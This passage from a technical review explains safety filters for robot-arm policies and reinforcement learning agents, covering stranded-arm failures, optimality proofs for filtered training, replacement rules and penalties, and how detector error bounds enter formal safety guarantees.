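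VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS in simulation, but the share of runs it completed without a collision was no higher (52.1%, compared with 54.4% for AEGIS).

### Safe but stranded

The one-dimensional case shows how an arm can stay safe but fail to reach its goal. The policy keeps outputting forward motion, the filter keeps reducing the speed, and the gripper ends up almost motionless in front of the box. The filter slows the gripper instead of steering it around the box because slowing down is closer to the policy's action than moving sideways. The quadratic program considers only the current step, and its objective doesn't include reaching the goal. The gripper may slide past a rounded obstacle, but only if it approaches off-centre.

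An arm can also get stuck after avoiding the obstacle. The filter may push it into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy's actions become unreliable. Hu and colleagues saw this when AEGIS moved the arm higher than it usually went in the training data. In some of VLPSA's failures, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

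In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, protecting more of the arm raised the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9%. Huang and colleagues measured the problem on a full-size physical arm with an obstacle always in its direct path. Grounding DINO and a depth camera located the obstacle, so these results include real detection errors. Every run without a filter ended in a collision, and no run with one did. The completion rates, from 20 runs each, were:

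| Task and policy | No filter, usual demonstrations | Filter, usual demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Close drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Close drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With π0.5, adding the filter made the arm safe but almost useless. The last two columns are for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, 200 per task, but with more variety. In one set, people guided the arm along curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way. In the other, they steered it over or around obstacles. Both sets included positions that the filter might push the arm into.

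The varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. In the sponge task, π0.5 without the filter avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Policies can also get stuck without a filter. In Cui and colleagues' tests with hand-held objects, the better-trained π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so almost 39% failed without a collision. Common causes were stopping too cautiously, moving back and forth, and reaching positions from which the arm could not continue. A conventional motion planner given exact positions succeeded in 87% of runs without any collisions, so most tasks had a safe solution.

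### Steering around the obstacle

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), by a different research group (Park, Hong and colleagues), adds a route to the quadratic program. The method uses the policy's predicted actions to work out the gripper's path. If the path enters an obstacle's ellipsoid, the method generates one route to the left and one to the right. Each has three waypoints: one before the obstacle, one after it and one back on the original path. The method scores both routes for clearance, progress, length and distance from the original path, then picks the better one.

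The program then has two terms to minimise:

$$\|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\|u - u_{\text{route}}\|^2$$

Here u_route is a movement towards the next waypoint, and λ sets its weight. The barrier condition remains a strict constraint. Suppose the gripper is 0.5 centimetres from the flat side of a box, the policy proposes moving forward at 0.3 metres per second, and u_route is 0.2 metres per second sideways. The ordinary filter outputs 0.05 forward and no sideways movement. With λ = 1, the solution is 0.05 forward and 0.1 sideways, so the gripper starts to go around the box.

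On SafeLIBERO, this raised the proportion of complete, collision-free runs from 47.2% with AEGIS (151 of 320) to 49.7% (159 of 320), a gain of only eight runs. In one group of tasks, the proportion rose from 41.3% to 55.0%, but in another it fell from 73.8% to 67.5%. Park, Hong and colleagues do not state whether the obstacle positions came from perception or from the simulator, so it is unclear whether the results include detection errors.

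The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) intervenes earlier, while π0.5 is still generating its actions. The model starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of ten actions. After each refinement, the method predicts the gripper's path and changes the sequence only as much as needed to satisfy the discrete-time barrier condition along the whole path. The model's next refinement takes this correction into account, so the arm can begin to turn well before it reaches the obstacle.

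The arm avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed 81.6% of tasks. It completed 76.8% of the long tasks, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. But English and colleagues took the obstacle positions directly from the simulator, while their figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues obtained with perception. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of exact positions. The results also don't show how detection errors would affect the method.

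Other systems back away from the obstacle before trying again. In *CarryOn* (2026), the robot retreats and checks again if the filter blocks the first action in a sequence. *SafeLoop* (2026) stores safe positions during the task and returns the arm to one of them when it predicts a hazard. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses to a blocked movement: holding still, retreating, trying a fixed list of alternatives, and searching for an allowed movement close to the original. If the search finds no suitable movement, the arm holds still.

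## Training the agent behind the filter

VSRL's agent learns with the filter in place from its first step, unlike the robot arm policies in the previous section, which had finished learning before anyone added a filter. The agent acts only in a filtered environment, where a blocked action has the effect of an allowed one. What it can learn depends on how this environment is related to the original.

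### How the filter changes the environment

In the original environment, let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let R(s, a) be the expected reward. The controller monitor allows some set of actions in each state, written A_ok(s), which contains n actions. Hunt and colleagues define the filtered environment by changing T and R for blocked actions only:

$$T'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \in A_{ok}(s)} T(s,b,s') & \text{if } a \text{ is blocked} \end{cases}$$

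$$R'(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \in A_{ok}(s)} R(s,b) & \text{if } a \text{ is blocked} \end{cases}$$

Proposing a blocked action therefore has the same effect as choosing one of the allowed actions at random. Suppose a vehicle can accelerate, coast or brake, and the filter blocks acceleration. If coasting earns 3 points in this step and braking earns 1, proposing to accelerate earns 2 on average. The vehicle is equally likely to end up where coasting or braking would have taken it.

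Learning in this environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraints. Even a policy that always proposes accelerating towards walls is acceptable, because the filter blocks those actions before they reach the motors. The agent also can't reach states that only blocked actions lead to. Hunt and colleagues suggest that this could speed up learning, since the agent has fewer states to learn about.

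### Why the best filtered policy is the best safe policy

Hunt and colleagues call a policy safe if it gives zero probability to every action the monitor would block. Two lemmas connect these policies to the filtered environment.

The first lemma is that a safe policy visits the same states with the same probabilities, and earns the same expected reward, in both environments. This is because the policy never proposes a blocked action, and the environments differ only in what blocked actions do.

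The second lemma is that every policy in the filtered environment, safe or not, matches some safe policy in the original one. To construct the match, take the probability that the policy gives to blocked actions and share it equally among the allowed ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi'(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b\ \text{blocked}} \pi'(b \mid s) \quad \text{for allowed } a$$

For the earlier agent with four actions, this gives probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, as listed for random replacement. An unfiltered agent that used these probabilities would run the same mixture of actions as the filtered agent. Since this holds in every state, the two policies earn the same expected total reward.

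Now let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy in the original environment and V′(π) its reward in the filtered one. Let π* be the best safe policy, π′ the best policy in the filtered environment, and g(π′) the safe policy that matches π′. Then

$$V'(\pi') \ \ge\ V'(\pi^*) \ =\ V(\pi^*) \ \ge\ V(g(\pi')) \ =\ V'(\pi')$$

The first step holds because π′ is the best policy in the filtered environment, and the second follows from the first lemma. The third holds because π* is the best safe policy, and the last follows from the second lemma. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the quantities in it are equal. Therefore, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

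According to Theorem 2 in the 2020 version of Hunt and colleagues' paper, if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, it converges to the best safe policy when used with the filter. The argument above shows which policy is best in the filtered environment, but not that the algorithm will find it. For example, a program that always returns one memorised route may be optimal in the original environment but do badly once the filter blocks part of that route. The theorem therefore also requires the algorithm to converge in the filtered environment.

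The theorem in the 2021 version covers only the optimal policies and no longer includes convergence. Hunt and colleagues add that existing convergence proofs carry over if they do not depend on special properties of the original environment. They also prove a result that applies to agents that never reach the optimum. If one policy earns 5 points more than another in the filtered environment, its safe counterpart earns 5 points more than the other's in the original environment.

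In all these results, "safe" means "allowed by this monitor at the detected coordinates". If the monitor is too strict, the agent converges to the best of a poor set of policies. If the detector is wrong, the optimality result still holds, but the policy may not be safe. Suppose that, in the game where crashes create new messes to collect, the detector always misses an obstacle in one corner. The best allowed policy would then crash into that obstacle, because the crash earns reward and the filter does not prevent it.

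### When the filter costs nothing

A monitor that allows only braking satisfies VSRL's theorem, but the vehicle would be useless. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) identifies the condition under which a filter does not reduce long-run reward. Its perfect filter blocks actions that could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which the agent can remain safe forever, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

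Let φ(s, a) be the action that runs when the agent proposes a, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for running a and then acting as well as possible. The core of the proof is that

$$\max_{a \in A} Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

In every state, the maximum value is the same whether the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, or the agent may choose only safe actions. This is because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other proposal with a safe action. The best achievable total reward is therefore also the same. The result holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, including a fixed fallback or the safe action closest to the proposal. Choosing the replacement at random gives the same maximum, because an average over safe actions cannot exceed the best of them.

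The theorem requires every training run to start inside the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment's rules to stay the same over time. Any conditions the learning algorithm needs to converge, such as trying every action often enough, must also hold in the filtered environment. The same filter must stay in place after training.

Oh and colleagues write that they prove "for the first time" that such a filter does not reduce long-run performance. They cite VSRL but argue that it falls short because it does not identify the largest safe set. The distinction is correct because VSRL compares the agent only with other policies that its monitor allows. But a perfect monitor allows all the safe policies, and VSRL's theorem then gives the same conclusion for a finite list of actions, so most of the argument was available in 2020. Oh and colleagues add the explicit condition on the filter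 and extend the proof to continuous actions, other replacement rules and policies that are only nearly optimal.

Few real monitors meet that condition. The braking condition comes close if the vehicle knows the gap exactly, because it blocks an acceleration only when the vehicle could not stop in time afterwards. A margin for detection errors makes it stricter. The ground-robot model that VSRL used is also stricter than necessary, because it uses a simplified measure of distance. In these cases the filter may reduce the reward, and the theorem does not show by how much.

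### VSRL's four test environments

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then changes the policy by a limited amount. They compared PPO alone with PPO behind the filter in four simple simulated environments:

- **Xs and Os.** The agent collects Xs and avoids Os, with the rewards described earlier.
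- **Cruise control.** A car has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding.** The agent starts at a random position and has to reach a green goal among red obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the run.
- **Messes.** The agent has to collect every mess and then reach a goal. As described earlier, any obstacle it hits turns into new messes.

In the last environment, a crash does not end the run, so an agent could crash deliberately and then clean up for extra reward. The 2020 results are medians over at least four training runs:

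| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The median over four runs could be 0 even if one run had violations, but Hunt and colleagues also state that VSRL encountered no unsafe states in any environment. PPO alone did not always learn to avoid unsafe objects, even by the end of training. The 2021 version has different figures for Xs and Os. PPO's reward is 10, with 14,108 unsafe actions, and VSRL's is 14.5, again with no unsafe actions. The other three rows are the same.

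The filter helped most in cruise control, where VSRL earned almost twice as much reward as PPO. Hunt and colleagues explain that a safe policy with the highest possible reward is very easy to learn in this environment. In Fulton and Platzer's 2018 cruise control experiment, however, the filtered car avoided crashes but usually lost the car in front.

The results for the messes are less informative than the design suggests. If PPO had learned to profit from crashes, it should have earned more than VSRL, but it earned slightly less. Both agents ended with negative rewards, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that both struggled with this task and with goal finding. They attribute the difficulty to runs ending when the agent hits an obstacle, but by their own description this happens only in goal finding. The experiment shows that the filter prevented crashes in a game that rewards them, but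 not how it performs against an agent that has learned to exploit that reward well.

Detecting objects was also much easier in these images than in those from a real camera, because the games used the same simple graphics that the detector had trained on. Hunt and colleagues report that the filter worked despite bounded detection errors, but they do not report how large those errors were. The zeros in the table therefore show that the detector was accurate enough for these games, but they do not show how much error the filter can tolerate.

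### Tests with a learned filter

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls or drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a square of walls. The car received simulated distance readings and motion measurements instead of camera images, so the tests did not involve an object detector.

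Two filters were compared, both based on a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car is still in a safe state, and switches to the fallback policy if it is not. The rollout-based filter uses the simulator to look up to 100 steps ahead, running the proposed action and then the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car can reach a known safe state, such as a standstill.

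The rollout-based filter allowed no safety violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of the two unfiltered methods. Those methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), with runs that ended after a violation, and constrained policy optimization, which limits the average number of violations instead of ruling them out. SAC also trained the filtered agents.

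The filter's zero violations depend on its predicting each action's effect with the same simulator that then carries it out, an advantage a real car would not have. The results for the value-based filter are also somewhat favourable, because Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for each task and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations.

With either filter, the agents' final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, agents with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned a higher reward. The theorem does not predict a higher reward, because an unfiltered agent could in principle learn the same safe policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from making unproductive attempts near the walls, where high speed often leads to a collision. The benefit was smaller in the goal task, where the direct route often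 has no obstacles.

### How the replacement rule affects learning

The best achievable reward is the same under every replacement rule, but the agent may learn to reach it more easily under some rules than others. Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement partly for this reason. They argue that if the filter always substitutes the same action, the agent cannot distinguish a blocked action from its substitute and so has no reason to avoid the blocked one. Random replacement makes the outcome less predictable, which should discourage the agent from proposing blocked actions.

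Algorithms such as PPO maximise expected reward, so the average outcome matters more than its unpredictability. Suppose the filter blocks acceleration, and the agent can expect 10 points in total if it coasts and 4 if it brakes. Proposing to accelerate then earns 7 points on average if the filter chooses between the two at random, and 4 if it always brakes. Proposing to coast earns more in both cases, so the agent has an incentive to stop proposing acceleration.

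When braking is the only allowed action, accelerating and braking have exactly the same result under either rule, so the agent cannot learn from the reward to prefer braking. Without the filter, a wrong action would be most dangerous in these states.

Replacing an action with the closest allowed one causes a similar problem for robots with continuous actions. In the earlier example of a gripper 2 centimetres from a box, the filter limits the speed to 0.2 metres per second. It reduces proposed speeds of 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.2, so both proposals earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

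Filtering can stop a policy from improving because many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward for each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. Suppose the filter reduces any gripper speed above 0.2 metres per second to 0.2, the best speed is 0.1, and the policy currently proposes 0.3. An accurate critic predicts the same reward for every speed above 0.2, so it gives the policy no direction in which to move. The gripper keeps moving at 0.2, and the policy never learns to slow it down. Markgraf and colleagues show a case like this with a simulated drone. They add that an inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow.

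Another option is to build the filter into the policy, so that each update takes into account how the filter changes the action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same as with the filter in the environment. Aliasing affects this option too, because a small change to a blocked proposal may not change the action that runs. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, some training runs failed to converge. Adding penalties for blocked proposals fixed this. With the penalties, the built-in filter matched or outperformed the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

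### Which action to record

A learning algorithm improves the policy using records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the filter replaces an action, engineers must decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one that ran. VSRL records the proposed action, and so do Oh and colleagues. This fits the theory, because in the filtered environment the reward results from the proposed action.

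Recording the action that ran describes the original environment more accurately, but it can bias the updates of on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to learn from actions that the current policy chose. In the example with four actions, the policy gives the second action a probability of 0.1, but random replacement runs it 30% of the time, so PPO would receive three times as many records of that action as its policy should produce. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, can learn from actions that another policy chose.

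Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each of five combinations of algorithm and action type ten times. The differences were clearest on the drone task. Recording the executed action lowered the reward when the filter replaced the agent's action with a random one, especially with PPO. It raised the reward when the filter substituted the closest allowed action, perhaps because that action is usually more similar to the agent's own choice.

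The study also compared replacement rules, with the proposed action recorded in each case. Agents trained with random replacement earned more reward on average than those trained with closest-action replacement or with disallowed actions hidden, and the filter intervened less often. None of the filtered agents violated the specification, whereas the unfiltered ones still did after training had converged. These tests used the simulator's states and bounded disturbances, so they do not show whether the ranking would be the same with a camera and a detector.

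### Penalising blocked proposals

VSRL's agent receives no signal when the filter intervenes. Many other systems subtract a penalty from the reward, either a constant or an amount that grows with the size of the correction. A common choice for continuous actions is

$$w\,\|u - u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$$

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the one that runs, and w sets the weight. For the gripper with w = 1, a proposal of 0.3 metres per second costs 0.01 points and a proposal of 0.9 costs 0.49. The two proposals no longer earn the same reward, so the policy has a reason to move towards the allowed speeds.

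Unlike the accident penalties discussed at the start, this penalty is for a proposed action that never runs. It also leaves the best achievable reward unchanged. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it incurs no penalty, and no other policy can earn more than the best safe one, even before penalties are subtracted.

In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, the penalised agents earned more reward than the unfiltered ones. The researchers warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that the penalty could fail altogether if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it.

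Markgraf and colleagues found that the effect of a penalty depends on the task. With an algorithm whose policy picks actions with some randomness, a penalty greatly improved the results for a pendulum and a drone and slightly improved them for a heating system. It slightly reduced the reward in a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles. One likely reason is that a policy with random variation sometimes proposes blocked actions when it operates near the limit, so it can avoid the penalty only by keeping further away, which makes the path longer. The effect also depends on the penalty's weight w. With TD3 and the filter in the environment, large values of w made the pendulum results much worse.

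### Adding or removing the filter after training

By the second lemma, a policy trained behind the filter matches a safe policy only while the filter is running. Without the filter, the policy's own proposals reach the motors, so the agent with four actions would run the blocked action 60% of the time. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examined this problem with several filters and learning algorithms, and concluded that training with a filter always risks making the agent dependent on it. It also found that on-policy algorithms benefit more from training with a filter.

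A penalty for blocked proposals reduces the agent's dependence on the filter, because it gives the agent a reason to choose allowed actions even when only one remains. The policy may still be unsafe without the filter, since it can stop triggering the filter in states it visits often and still propose a dangerous action in a rare one. The safety proof covers only actions that pass the monitor, so engineers who remove the filter also lose the guarantee.

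The opposite change, training without a filter and adding one afterwards, causes a different problem because the policy has not learned how the filter will alter its actions. It may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, making the machine switch back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this in simulation and on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. They found that including the filter in training improves performance because the controller learns to account for it. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the drone experiments also confirmed that penalties proportional to the filter's correction often work better than constant penalties or none.

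*FAITH* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that learns both the filter and the policy. When the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter, the reward fell because PPO did not adapt to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly. The researchers suggest this happened because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made it harder to learn a good filter. A new PPO policy trained through the finished filter performed about as well as the full method and stayed safe in 99.98% of runs on one task and 100% on another.

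A filter can also help an agent learn skills other than avoiding hazards. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent chooses a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a drone. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

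## What is guaranteed when coordinate errors have a known bound

Hunt and colleagues prove a theorem that is meant to cover every run of VSRL, provided the detector's errors never exceed a known bound ε. VSRL also took no unsafe actions when tested in four games, but those tests cover only the runs that took place.

### VSRL's safety theorem

Write ψ(s) for the coordinates that the detector extracts from image s. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

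1. Every detected position is within ε of the true one, and the number of objects has a known upper limit.
2. The detected coordinates are safe at the start, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers at least one safe action.
3. The motion model, plant, leaves nothing out. If an action can lead from image s to image s′, then plant can lead from ψ(s) to ψ(s′).
4. The description of the controller, ctrl, leaves nothing out in the same sense.

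If these hold and Algorithm 1 selects every action, then Theorem 1 concludes that safe(ψ(s_i)) is true at every step i.

The proof is by induction on the time step, using an invariant J. KeYmaera X has already proved that init implies J, that each round of ctrl and plant preserves J, and that J implies safe. The coordinates detected in the first image, ψ(s₀), satisfy init, so they satisfy J. For the inductive step, we assume that ψ(s_i) satisfies J. The action passed the monitor, so ctrl allows it, and by assumption 3 the next coordinates, ψ(s_{i+1}), are a possible result of plant. Because the round preserves J, ψ(s_{i+1}) satisfies J too. Every list of detected coordinates in the run therefore satisfies J, and so satisfies safe.

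The error bound ε appears in assumption 1 but not in this argument. In their appendix, Hunt and colleagues restate the theorem with two conditions, a safe start and a correct model, and neither includes ε.

### Detected safety and true safety

The theorem's conclusion is about ψ(s_i), the coordinates the detector reports, so a vehicle can collide while those coordinates are safe. In the earlier braking example, two position errors of up to 0.25 metres each could make a gap look 0.5 metres longer than it was. With the plain specification d > 0, a detected gap of 0.3 metres counts as safe, although the vehicle may already be touching the wall.

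The specification therefore has to include the margin. If it requires a detected gap of more than 0.5 metres, and the error in the gap is at most 0.5 metres, then the true gap is greater than zero. In the VSRL paper's introductory example, the specification requires the gap to exceed ε instead of zero, and the braking condition subtracts ε from the gap before comparing it with the stopping distance. Assumption 1 is needed only to get from detected positions to true ones. The theorem does not cover that step, so whoever writes the specification has to handle it.

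### A stationary object that seems to move

Assumption 3 can fail even when detection errors are small, because it requires the detected coordinates to follow the motion model. For example, if a vehicle is parked 5 metres from a wall, its speed is zero, so plant keeps the gap constant. The detector might still report a gap of 5.4 metres in one image and 4.7 in the next, with every position within 0.25 metres of the truth. No run of plant leads from 5.4 to 4.7 while the vehicle is parked, so the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply.

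The detected position of a stationary object can jump by up to 2ε between two images, from one end of its error range to the other. The gap between two detected positions can jump by up to 4ε, or 1 metre in this example. Assumption 3 therefore fails for a parked vehicle if the detector's output for it varies at all, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems".

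This induction step failed in the earlier example of a braking car whose filter ran out of actions, even though every error was within the bound. Assumption 2 also failed, because no action passed the next check.

One crude fix is to treat jitter in the detected coordinates as movement and raise the hazard's assumed top speed to cover it. If ε is 0.25 metres and the filter decides every 0.5 seconds, a stationary hazard can appear to move at 1 metre per second. A vehicle that coasts at 6 metres per second until the next decision and then brakes with B = 4 needs two seconds to stop, so the required gap grows by 2 metres. With ten decisions per second, the apparent speed is 5 metres per second and the vehicle needs 1.6 seconds to stop, so the gap grows by 8 metres. A margin for the hazard's position error would add only 0.25 metres.

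### Putting the measurement into the proof

Mitsch and Platzer make the measurement part of the program that the prover analyses. They write y for a true value that nobody can observe, ŷ for its measurement and Δ for the error bound. After each motion, the program sets ŷ to an arbitrary value within Δ of y, so the proof has to cover every pattern of jitter. They then replace the invariant J with a stronger condition:

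$$\forall y \in [\hat y - \Delta,\ \hat y + \Delta]:\ J(y)$$

The stronger condition requires J to hold for every true value that is possible given the measurement. Engineers have to prove that each round of control, motion and measurement preserves this condition. J then holds for the true state, because the true value is always one of the possible ones.

The stronger condition can be difficult to preserve because the next measurement may be less favourable than the last. Suppose a parked vehicle has a true gap of 0.2 metres and Δ is 0.5. A measurement of 0.6 means the gap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1, all safe. If the next measurement is 0.3, the range becomes −0.2 to 0.8, which includes a collision, so the condition fails even though nothing moved. Mitsch and Platzer leave the design of controllers that preserve the condition to other research.

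For the braking vehicle, a different order of events gives a simpler proof. In an appendix, Mitsch and Platzer describe a pattern that researchers have used for ground robots, in which each round starts with a measurement and J concerns only the true state. With d for the true gap and d̂ for the measured one, the induction has two cases:

- **An action passes the check at d̂ − Δ.** The true gap is at least that large, and a larger gap only makes the braking condition easier to meet. The action would therefore have passed at the true gap too, so J still holds after the motion.
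- **No action passes.** The filter brakes fully without a test. J held for the true gap before this decision, and full braking preserves J whenever it holds.

The true gap therefore stays positive indefinitely, however the measurement errors vary within their bound. The argument depends on a fallback that is exempt from the check, and Algorithm 1 has none.

### All possible positions or some possible position

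The filter can also use measurements to check whether the world still follows the motion model. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 filter did this, but it assumed exact positions. With a noisy detector, an exact comparison would raise an alarm in almost every image.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore treat choosing an action and checking the model differently. An action must be safe for all true positions that the measurement allows, because any of them might be the real one. Two successive measurements pass the check if the model can connect some possible true position at the first to some possible true position at the second. In dL, with α for one round of the program, the check is

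$$\exists y \in [\hat y - \Delta,\ \hat y + \Delta]:\ \langle \alpha \rangle\,(\text{the new measurement})$$

Suppose a vehicle coasts towards a wall at 6 metres per second. The measured gap is 20 metres and the error bound Δ is 0.5 metres, so the true gap is between 19.5 and 20.5 metres. Half a second later, the true gap should be between 16.5 and 17.5 metres, and the new measurement should be between 16 and 18. If the detector reports 15.8 metres, then the vehicle or the wall has moved in a way that the model excludes, or the detector's error has exceeded Δ in at least one of the measurements.

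The check requires only that some possible position fit, because requiring all of them to fit would reject ordinary jitter. The filter must choose actions that are safe for every possible position, or the agent could drive into the wall. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the true state satisfies J after each step that passes the check if the controller preserves the stronger condition and the sensor stays within its bound.

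The check is a simple form of what Fulton and colleagues call physical plausibility, one of the properties over time that they want future tools to verify for vision systems. It cannot confirm the error bound, because a detector that places the wall 3 metres too far away in every image still produces consistent measurements.

### Slow drift and the rolling estimate

A check on two measurements at a time can miss a slow departure from the model. Each pair may differ from the prediction by up to 2Δ, and these differences can accumulate. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n steps the true value can be up to

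$$2\Delta(n+1)$$

away from where the model would put it, even if every pair passes. With Δ = 0.5 and two decisions per second, that is 11 metres after five seconds.

For example, suppose the filter treats a pedestrian as a fixed object, but the pedestrian walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves 0.75 metres in each half-second step, which is less than the permitted 1 metre, so every pair can pass.

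A rolling estimate detects the movement by keeping a range of true values that fit all the measurements so far. At each step, it shifts the previous range by the predicted motion and discards any values that the new measurement rules out. If the measurements of the pedestrian happen to be exact, the ranges along the road are:

| Time (s) | Measured position (m) | Range from this measurement (m) | Range that fits all measurements (m) |
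|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 19.50 to 20.50 | 19.50 to 20.50 |
| 0.5 | 19.25 | 18.75 to 19.75 | 19.50 to 19.75 |
| 1.0 | 18.50 | 18.00 to 19.00 | none |

After one second, no fixed position fits all three measurements, so the monitor raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer give a similar example with an aircraft whose constant speed of 0.5 is measured to within 0.1. The pairwise check accepts a gradual drift for two steps and raises an alarm only when a single step exceeds 0.2.

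There is no need to store old measurements, because the two ends of the range summarise them. The range never widens, and it usually narrows if the errors vary from image to image. If the error is constant, the range stays as wide as it was after the first measurement.

The same range helps the filter choose actions. For the parked vehicle, the first measurement showed that the gap was at least 0.1 metres, and a later, less favourable measurement doesn't change that. For the braking car that ran out of actions, full braking passes a check based on the rolling range, although it failed one based on the latest image alone.

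Allowing for sensor errors makes the monitor longer. A filter can't search for a suitable true position at run time, so KeYmaera X and an external solver remove the "there is some y" from the formula beforehand, which can make the formula several times longer. Mitsch and Platzer counted the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in several monitors for pairs of measurements. Adding sensor uncertainty raised the count from 19 to 100 for a water tank, from 74 to 206 for train control and from 197 to 877 for road traffic.

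For a robot avoiding obstacles, the final formula had 10,980 operators. Checking the safety proof and deriving the monitor took about 32 minutes on a laptop-class processor, and the program stopped trying to simplify the result after two minutes. A computer can still evaluate the formula in well under a millisecond, because it contains only arithmetic on known numbers. But nobody could review it by hand, so engineers have to rely on the proof that produced it.

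### Errors in speed

The braking condition depends on speed as well as position, and a margin for position doesn't cover an error in speed. To be safe for all possible speeds, the filter has to use the highest speed that the measurement allows. Suppose the vehicle's measured speed is 6 metres per second, correct to within 0.5, with B = 4 and T = 0.5 as before. For coasting, the required gap is then

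$$6.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{6.5^2}{2 \times 4} = 3.25 + 5.28 = 8.53 \text{ metres}$$

instead of 7.5. The margin of 0.5 metres for position errors comes on top:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Exact speed (m) | Speed within 0.5 m/s (m) | With position margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9.375 | 10.53 | 11.03 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 8.53 | 9.03 |
| −4 | 4.5 | 5.28 | 5.78 |

In this example, the speed error adds twice as much to the required margin as the position error when the vehicle coasts. The amount it adds also grows with speed, because each metre per second of error adds about 1 metre for every second the vehicle takes to stop. At 20 metres per second, the same speed error of 0.5 metres per second adds almost 2.8 metres, while the position error still adds 0.5 metres.

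When one car follows another, the filter has to use the highest possible speed for its own car and the lowest for the car in front. In the earlier car-following example, the front car's braking distance shortened the required gap by 2.25 metres. If the front car's speed of 6 metres per second is estimated from pairs of images, with an error of up to 4 metres per second, the car might be moving at only 2 metres per second. The filter can then shorten the gap by only 0.25 metres, so most of the benefit of measuring the front car's speed is lost.

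Mitsch and Platzer apply the same principle to an aircraft that measures an intruder's speed. The aircraft may fly straight or start an evasive circle only if the safety condition for that manoeuvre holds for every speed within the error bound.

### What larger margins cost

A filter with a sufficient margin stays safe as the error bound ε grows, but it allows fewer actions. Suppose both positions come from the detector, so the margin is 2ε. The vehicle's speed is exactly 6 metres per second and the detected gap is 10 metres.

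| ε (m) | Gap after subtracting 2ε (m) | Allowed accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.5 | +2, 0, −4 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0, −4 |
| 1.5 | 7 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | none |

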